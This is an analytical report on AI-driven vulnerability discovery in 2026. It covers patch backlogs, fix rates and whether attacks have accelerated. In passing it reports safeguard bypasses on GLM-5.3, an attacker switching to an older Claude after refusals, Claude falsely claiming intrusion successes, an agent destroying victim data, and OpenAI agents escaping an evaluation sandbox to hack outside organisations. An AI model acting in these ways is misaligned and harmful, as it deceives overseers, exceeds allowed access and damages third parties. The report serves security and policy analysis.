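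GLM-5.3 has safeguards, but they are weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But CAISI had also found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2 allowed it to help develop exploits.

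Open-weight models can be precise as well as capable. On Conduit, GLM-5.3 reached 85% precision and the best DeepSeek configuration reached 94.5%. At those rates, an attacker would need little more than one check on average to find a real bug in similar code, although many such bugs might not be exploitable.

Defenders can download the same models as attackers, and they have had earlier access to the strongest models. Anthropic gave selected defenders Mythos about four months before GLM-5.3 came out. OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, one with Astra's abilities would arrive between January and May 2027.

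## Where do findings pile up on the defending side?

A head start of a few months helps defenders only if they fix the vulnerabilities they find before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic's open-source programme provides the most detailed public record of defenders' progress, because the company counts findings at each stage from first suspicion to patch.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

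According to Anthropic, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, the 94.2% precision discussed earlier. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects, but the firms had reviewed only 1,862 of these. The other 3,225 went straight to maintainers and may include false positives. Maintainers had patched 629 of the reported findings.

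The table compares these counts with the ones Anthropic published on 22 May.

| Stage | 22 May | 2 November | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 1.6 times |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 3.4 times |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 3.5 times |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 | 4.0 times |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 2.9 times |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3.2 times |
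| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 2.5 times |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 6.5 times |

Patches grew fastest, but from a very low base. Subtracting each stage from the one before it shows where findings are waiting.

| Findings waiting for | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 19,990 | 28,365 |
| A report to the maintainers, after a firm has confirmed them | up to 1,259 | up to 4,147 |
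| A patch, after a report | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The first row leaves out findings that Anthropic sent directly, because they skipped review. The second row is an upper limit, because some confirmed findings were already known and need no report. The backlog awaiting review is by far the largest, but it grew by only 42%, while the other two roughly tripled.

Between the two dates, Claude added an average of about 640 candidates a week, the firms reviewed about 190, Anthropic sent about 150 reports and maintainers patched about 23. If no new candidates arrived, the firms would need almost three years to finish reviewing at that pace. Maintainers would need almost four years to patch what they have already received, although some of those reports are false or describe bugs that nobody intends to fix.

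### Is review the rate-limiting step?

Anthropic says it has reported only some of its findings because independent human review is the "rate limiting step". A reviewer has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report. The company repeated the point in October in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), when it had more than 29,000 candidates and had reviewed about 6,000.

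It is fair to say that human review limits the number of confirmed findings. The firms confirm almost everything they review, so more reviewers would mean more confirmed bugs. But if review also limited patching, confirmed findings would go to maintainers at once, and findings that skipped review would be patched sooner.

Thousands of confirmed findings may be waiting to be reported, which Anthropic attributes to "capacity limitations". Part of the shortage is among maintainers. In May, several told Anthropic that they were severely overstretched, and some asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

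Unreviewed findings also get patched less often. Lbath and colleagues count 165 fixes among 3,216 findings sent directly (5%), and 464 among 1,871 that a firm had reviewed (25%). Their split differs from the dashboard's by nine findings.

That difference doesn't prove that review leads to patches, because the firms review the most severe findings first. In May, about 355 of the 467 reviewed reports concerned high or critical flaws, compared with 175 of the 1,129 direct reports. Maintainers had patched 14% of the severe findings they had received and 2% of the rest, so they may have been fixing the worst bugs first.

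Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day period, some fixes went uncounted because maintainers published no advisory, and the maintainers were overloaded. The 90-day period now explains much less of the shortfall. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May, about 60% of those findings would still have had no recorded patch more than five months later. Some of that 60% were probably duplicates or false alarms, but most probably weren't.

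Maintainers are also slower to reply, or at least further behind. They had acknowledged 91% of reports in May and 71% in November.

In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, and calls the result a "staggering failure". However, the dashboard's total rose by 208 between the same two counts, from 421 to 629. Cornelißen, in *Glasswing* (2026), concludes that only part of the criticism holds up when compared with the dashboard, and adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software.

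Even the higher count suggests that patching hasn't sped up much. Maintainers patched roughly 20 to 26 findings a week both before and after early September, while reports more than doubled, from about 2,300 in the ledger that Garrity examined in September to 5,087 on the November dashboard. Patches come weeks or months after reports, so the pace may still increase.

### Which reports get fixed

Other programmes show how much fix rates vary. Lbath and colleagues grouped them by how reports reach the owner of the code.

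| Programme | Route | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects | Built into the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| syzbot, which fuzzes the Linux kernel | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
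| Patch the Planet, run by the security firm Trail of Bits | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, through HackerOne | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |

Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. The share of reports that were genuine can't explain this gap on its own. Organisations judged 72% of XBOW's closed reports genuine, yet by June 2025 they had fixed only 12% of all its reports. Maintainers fixed Anthropic's reviewed findings at no higher a rate than those from syzbot, an automatic system that predates AI bug finders, even though nearly all of Anthropic's were real by the firms' standard.

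The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking, because the programmes also differ in their targets, in the severity and validity of their findings, and in how long maintainers have had to act. Many of Project Zero's reports, for example, go to large companies with paid security teams. The three curated programmes also sent only 525 reports in total, so no maintainer faced thousands at once. Despite their low fix rate, Anthropic's reviewed findings led to 464 fixes, compared with 351 for Project Zero over three years.

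OSS-Fuzz is the exception, because it combined a very large number of reports with a high fix rate. Projects choose to join it and receive its reports as part of their ordinary work. Projects can evidently manage a large volume of findings under some conditions, at least for the kinds of crash a fuzzer finds.

Companies that scan their own code have made more progress on fixes. Mozilla, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft all shipped many times more fixes than before. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mainly because they were fixing their own code instead of waiting for volunteers. wolfSSL, whose encryption library did well in the precision figures, says its mean time from report to fix is 36 hours.

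At these companies, the people who receive a finding know what the code is supposed to do, and fixing it is their job. But the number of fixes a company ships doesn't measure how many findings are still waiting, and none of the three large vendors has published counts like Anthropic's.

The time companies take to fix flaws reported by outsiders has hardly changed. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. In the latest quarter it was 148 days, but that figure comes from only 28 cases. Chrome's developers now fix flaws reported by outsiders a little faster than before, and they fix those whose reports credit an AI system in 16 to 26 days.

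### When someone else finds the same bug

An attacker who independently finds a bug in a defender's queue can still use it. While the bug waits, finding it first has not helped the defenders or the software's users.

How often this happens is uncertain. The older estimate is that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days a year. If the same rate applied to Anthropic's 4,458 reported but unpatched findings, and all of them were real, outsiders would rediscover about 250 a year. Some of those outsiders would be defenders. But the estimate comes from 2017, when finding serious bugs was slow expert work.

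The rate is probably higher now. Public vulnerability records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, according to Lbath and colleagues. More people searching the same popular software should find the same bugs more often, as happened with the PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks. Linux maintainers now ask finders to treat any bug they discover with a language model as already public.

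Different models also find many of the same bugs. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study of Conduit, 227 of the 265 confirmed vulnerabilities were each found by at least two of the 24 configurations. That overlap is probably higher than it would be among people searching independently, because every configuration examined the same program and used the same tool to choose which files to examine.

More direct evidence comes from the 18 findings that, according to Garrity, maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else may have found those bugs, or a developer may have removed them while changing the code for another reason. Either way, defenders made the patches, so they don't show that attackers had found the bugs. We also can't calculate a rate from these findings, because the ledger gives details mainly for fixed bugs.

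The ledger marked 1,654 findings as duplicates by November, up from two in September. Anthropic uses "duplicate" in the ledger for a finding that matches another of its own findings, so the increase shows that Claude reported the same bugs more than once. It is not direct evidence that other people are finding and fixing the bugs while Anthropic waits, which is how VulnCheck interprets it. It may be a sign that some of these bugs are easy to find again with the same model.

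A patch creates another queue, because maintainers can publish a fix long before everyone installs it. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. This queue is the most dangerous one for a given bug, since an attacker can build an exploit from the patch without rediscovering the bug.

### Requiring proof and pausing bounties

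One remedy is to make finders do the checking. In 2026, Google's and GitHub's bounty programmes adopted rules that require proof with each report. This should save maintainers time and keep out most invented flaws. However, Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of the rules' effect and rate the evidence for them as weak.

Strict rules would also exclude real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Proof shortens only the first part of a maintainer's work, confirming that the flaw is real. syzbot reports crashes its fuzzer has already observed, yet kernel developers fixed only about a quarter of them within 90 days.

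Pausing bounties should discourage people who send guesses hoping for a reward. The number of reports to curl kept rising anyway, but AI tools improved at the same time, so curl's experience can't show whether this works. Ending payments could also reduce the number of good reports, because careful researchers lose income too.

### Paying for review, or skipping it

Paying more reviewers could clear much of the backlog of unreviewed candidates. At the $200 per check used in earlier examples, reviewing the 28,365 waiting candidates would cost about $5.7 million, if enough qualified reviewers were available. But if only half of the candidates were real, maintainers would have about 14,000 more bugs to fix. At 20 hours per fix, that is about 140 years of full-time work for one person.

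Lbath and colleagues therefore advise funders to pay for reviewing, patching and adapting patches to older versions before paying for more findings. They say they deduced this from their results and that nobody has tested it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in Claude credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, after $4 million in donations. Patching is one of the fund's priorities. Credits can pay for AI-written patches and automatic tests, but can't directly pay volunteers for the hours they spend deciding whether to accept a change.

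Anthropic also lets projects skip the outside review. Its *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes an opt-in service that sends projects each report as soon as a scan finishes. The company intends it for projects that already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws.

For those projects, the case for skipping review is stronger than it seems. If 94% of findings are real by the firms' standard, the firms' review removes only about six false reports in every hundred, and maintainers check the rest again. Maintainers also know better than the firms which bugs matter to their users.

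Maintainers would also miss the firms' other work: correcting Claude's severity ratings, looking for existing fixes and writing a usable report. They may also have to sort out repeated reports of the same bug. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. The November dashboard lists only 3,225, after Anthropic removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals. Well over a thousand reports may therefore have been duplicates or later withdrawals.

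The service had been running for less than four weeks when Anthropic published the November counts, so it is too early to judge it by its patches. OSS-Fuzz shows that an opt-in system can lead to many fixes, but a fuzzer crash is usually easier to interpret than an AI model's claim about a security boundary.

Finders can reduce the work further by sending a patch with each report. In its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic promises to suggest fixes where possible and to submit reports at a pace that maintainers can handle. Slower reporting gives maintainers less to handle at once, but it leaves known bugs unfixed for longer and gives others more time to find them. Good patches avoid that trade-off. According to Lbath and colleagues, maintainers merged 69% of the patches that one programme submitted, though somebody still has to read each patch before merging it.

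## Has cheaper checking shown up in real attacks?

Defenders' backlogs give attackers time to find the same bugs. If checking had been the main thing holding attackers back, automatic checks should have led to more or faster attacks in 2026. Public statistics show little sign of either, although several recent reports describe attackers who left most of the checking to AI agents.

### Twice as many records, but few extra attacks

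Published vulnerability records more than doubled in 2026, but two measures from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities give no sign that attacks sped up too. The catalogue lists a flaw once the agency has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues looked at vulnerabilities that CISA listed within 90 days of their public record. The median delay from record to listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and CISA listed 24% to 30% of each year's entries on or before the day of the record.

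Public exploit code didn't appear earlier either. In 2026, it appeared a median of five days after the vulnerability's record, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025. VulnCheck (2026) tracked more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities published in 2025, and links much of the growth in public exploit code to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. An attacker who collects exploits from public sites therefore also has to weed out false candidates.

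More vulnerability records don't necessarily mean more opportunities for attackers. Records that software makers and projects issue for their own products rose 2.8-fold, while those from third parties, such as independent researchers and bounty programmes, rose 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues suggest that code owners have gained most from AI bug finding so far. An owner can often publish the record and the fix together, so attackers can target only users who haven't updated.

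*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports similar results from VulnCheck's broader list of exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to the list in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of published vulnerabilities grew by 45%. The ratio of newly exploited to published vulnerabilities therefore fell to 1.4%, from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023.

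Attackers have exploited AI-found vulnerabilities about as often as others. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Garrity linked 126 published records to Anthropic's open-source programme, and attackers had exploited one of those flaws. But these lists contain only flaws that somebody reported and credited to AI. VulnCheck notes that the credits are incomplete because each organisation that issues records fills them in differently. The lists also omit any flaw that an attacker found with AI and kept secret.

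The median time from publication of a vulnerability's record to its appearance on VulnCheck's list did fall, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Both figures are much longer than the CISA-based median because they include vulnerabilities that attackers first exploited years after publication. The table, based on counts in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows which delays became more common.

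| First evidence of exploitation | 2025, average half-year | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the record | 128 | 116 |
| 1 to 31 days after | 40 | 75 |
| 32 to 365 days after | 114 | 156 |
| 1 to 2 years after | 46 | 56 |
| More than 2 years after | 114 | 92 |
| Total | 442 | 495 |

Exploitation in the first month after publication nearly doubled, while exploitation on or before the day of publication became slightly rarer. Attackers who use AI to build exploits from published fixes would produce this pattern. A larger supply of new vulnerability records would too, but the 45% growth in records explains only about half of the increase in first-month exploitation. The rest of the increase, about 17 vulnerabilities, could also reflect better reporting, since 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited vulnerability in those six months.

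### A mean of minus seven days

Google's Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*), which seems to contradict the CISA-based median.

Mandiant counts the days from a patch's publication to the first observed attack, as xm4ch1ne (2026) explains in *The find-fix asymmetry*. The result is negative if attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists. If attackers exploited four flaws 25 days before the patch and six flaws five days after it, the mean would be minus seven days, but the median would be plus five.

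Zero-days therefore have a large effect on Mandiant's mean. They made up 70% of the 138 exploited vulnerabilities that Mandiant analysed for 2023, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. If attackers start using a zero-day a month earlier, the mean falls, while a median time counted from the public record may not change.

Most of the fall in Mandiant's figure also came too early for AI to have caused it. The mean fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software, as Lbath and colleagues point out. Google counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, below an earlier record of 100, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted by zero-day exploits* (2026).

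Another security firm, Rapid7, found faster exploitation in CISA's catalogue. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median time to a CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to five, and the mean from 61 days to 28.5. Lbath and colleagues left out vulnerabilities that CISA listed after more than 90 days, which may explain why their median stayed flat. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly disclosed severe vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 in 2024. That increase came before Mythos and the open-weight models that followed it.

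### Claude's false claims in 2025

Individual cases can show who or what did the checking, which the totals can't. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded with a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. But Claude often overstated its results, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The human operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

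Human checking slowed the attacker in this case. However, the false claims Anthropic described were mainly about whether a step of the intrusion had worked, not whether a candidate vulnerability was real. Whether a step worked can be quick to check, for example by trying to log in to an account with a password.

Google's threat intelligence group reported in May 2026 that attackers were using AI to exploit vulnerabilities and gain access to systems. Lbath and colleagues cite that report as evidence that attackers use AI agents, but they found no source attributing a measurable share of intrusions to these agents.

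### Card theft at $25 a scan

By September 2026, at least one criminal was leaving nearly the whole attack to AI agents. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Gambit reconstructed from the attacker's server. The campaign began in July. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit identified at least 600,000 stolen credit card records from two companies and card-stealing code on the websites of five.

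The operator personally did little of the checking. Over 260 sessions, the operator typed 1,951 short instructions, only a few for each target. The operator used some to have the agent verify a suspected flaw and others to ask whether a report contained anything worth pursuing, so the AI did much of the triage as well as the verification.

The agents' reports also seem to have been more reliable than Claude's were in the espionage campaign. Gambit checked many of their claims against the stolen data and the malicious code on victims' websites, and those claims proved accurate. It then accepted other claims that it could check only against the agents' logs, so its count of victims may contain errors. Gambit thinks the true number is higher.

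The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a completed scan, not of a successful break-in. The operator's own review covered 101 scans, which cost between $3.13 and $79.31 each. If the operator breaks into about a quarter of the targets, as in the September attacks, scanning costs about $100 per compromised company, not counting the cost of the break-in. Gambit estimates that the operator spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over seven weeks. One $200 human check for each of the 105 September targets would have cost $21,000, more than the estimated AI spending for all seven weeks.

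The agents' mistakes could be much worse for the victims than for the operator. In one case, an agent destroyed the victim's data while removing traces of the attack.

### A hundred companies in October

A similar campaign began on 25 September. Within a few weeks, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies while a security researcher watched, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reported that the agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mainly online shops, and that Reuters couldn't determine whether the hacker stole any data.

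Cross (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* that the attacks cost about $5,000 in total and that each successful break-in took under 23 hours on average. That is about $50 per company breached and about $4 per site tried. More than 90% of the attempts failed, but each cost so little that the attacker could ignore the failures.

Failed attempts on live websites can alert the sites' owners, but that risk evidently didn't stop this campaign. Cross explains that small online shops rarely have tools that would detect an intrusion within a day.

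The two campaigns may be the work of one person. In both, the operator gave instructions in Chinese, targeted online shops and used the same open-source agent. Gambit published its findings and said it had acted to take down the first operator's servers, and the second campaign began three days later. If the same person ran both, they are weaker evidence that many criminals now work this way.

### Break-ins that nobody ordered

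Agents have also completed attacks that no person intended. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to leave their test environment. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited other unknown flaws in the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Lbath and colleagues report that Hugging Face and the evaluation group METR independently confirmed this, and cite similar events with models from Anthropic and Meta.

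Nobody directed the OpenAI agents to these targets, so they presumably had to work out for themselves which flaws were real. They were right less often than experts, but often enough to break into several systems.

PHP2Shell, the PHP flaw that three parties reported in October 2026, is harder to interpret. Amazon detected attackers exploiting it before it became public. Cross writes that AI-assisted research helped to identify critical PHP vulnerabilities that month, and that millions of exploitation attempts followed within days. This evidence doesn't show who exploited PHP2Shell first, or whether they found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone else. But most attempts on that scale need no new verification, because attackers can reuse one working exploit on every vulnerable site.

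### Why the statistics are flat

Lbath and colleagues suggest two explanations for the flat attack figures. Defenders may have handled the additional findings as quickly as before, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues capture. The researchers say the records aren't yet enough to distinguish between the two. Four more specific explanations lead to different predictions.

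| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Another step limits attackers | Extra confirmed vulnerabilities change little. Attacks increase when a later step, such as writing exploits, becomes cheaper. |
| Attackers have cheaper ways in | Most break-ins continue to start with deception or stolen access until exploiting flaws costs less. |
| Adoption lags | Attacks increase some months after capable tools become available to criminals. |
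| The records miss the attacks | Victims multiply while the lists of exploited vulnerabilities hardly grow. |

Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities, which suggests that a step other than checking limits them. They can take tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a year from public records, and somebody else has usually checked these already. Yet when the number of new records grew by 45%, the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities grew by only 10%. If a shortage of confirmed vulnerabilities had been holding attackers back, the number they exploited should have grown much more.

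One reason for the gap, as Rapid7 notes, is that exploitation still depends on each target's setup. But this argument is strongest for attackers who can make do with known flaws. Someone who needs a zero-day can't take it from a public list, and may still have to check many candidates.

AI may also be removing the other limits. In the campaigns against online shops, agents carried out the later steps too, and successful break-ins usually took less than a day.

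Many attackers have little use for an AI bug finder because they have easier ways in. Kutscher reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with exploits, 11% with deceptive phone calls, 10% with access from an earlier break-in and 6% with phishing emails. In ransomware attacks, access from an earlier break-in was the most common start, at 30%. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and organisational failures, and doesn't regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The security firm Recorded Future (2026) similarly calls AI-enabled attacks in the first half of 2026 "mostly additive" to established methods.

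Even so, exploits were the most common way in for the sixth year running. Many attackers evidently do need them and would benefit if they became cheaper. Exploiting flaws in online shops costs about $50 per company breached, so it may already be one of the cheaper ways in.

The statistics end too early to show an increase that began in the autumn, so they can't rule out a lag in adoption. VulnCheck's figures stop in June 2026, and the attack figures from Lbath and colleagues cover only records published up to mid-July. Gambit traces the campaign it describes back to July, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 came out in August. In the first half of the year, Recorded Future found that AI in malware mostly performed single functions instead of running whole operations.

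However, criminals didn't have to wait for the newest models. The operator in Gambit's report used an older version of Claude after newer ones refused. Any lag must therefore also have other causes, such as criminals needing time to learn new tools or being satisfied with their old ones.

Official records miss some attacks. VulnCheck runs vulnerable machines on the internet to see what attackers do to them. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities on those machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of the 61. But the number of vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication was also steady in VulnCheck's broader list, at roughly 200, so CISA's omissions alone can't explain the flat figures.

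Attacks like those on online shops could leave both lists almost unchanged. A flaw in one company's own website normally gets no CVE number, and the break-in that Sela documents in most detail relied largely on weaknesses in the victim's own systems. Both lists also count each vulnerability once, whether attackers use it against one site or a million. VulnCheck's list does reflect some growth in website attacks, since a third of its newly exploited vulnerabilities were in software for managing websites, a larger share than in the past.

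Secret attacks enter the records late, if at all. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the vulnerability. If that is still typical, many zero-day attacks that began in the second half of 2026 won't appear in the statistics until 2027.
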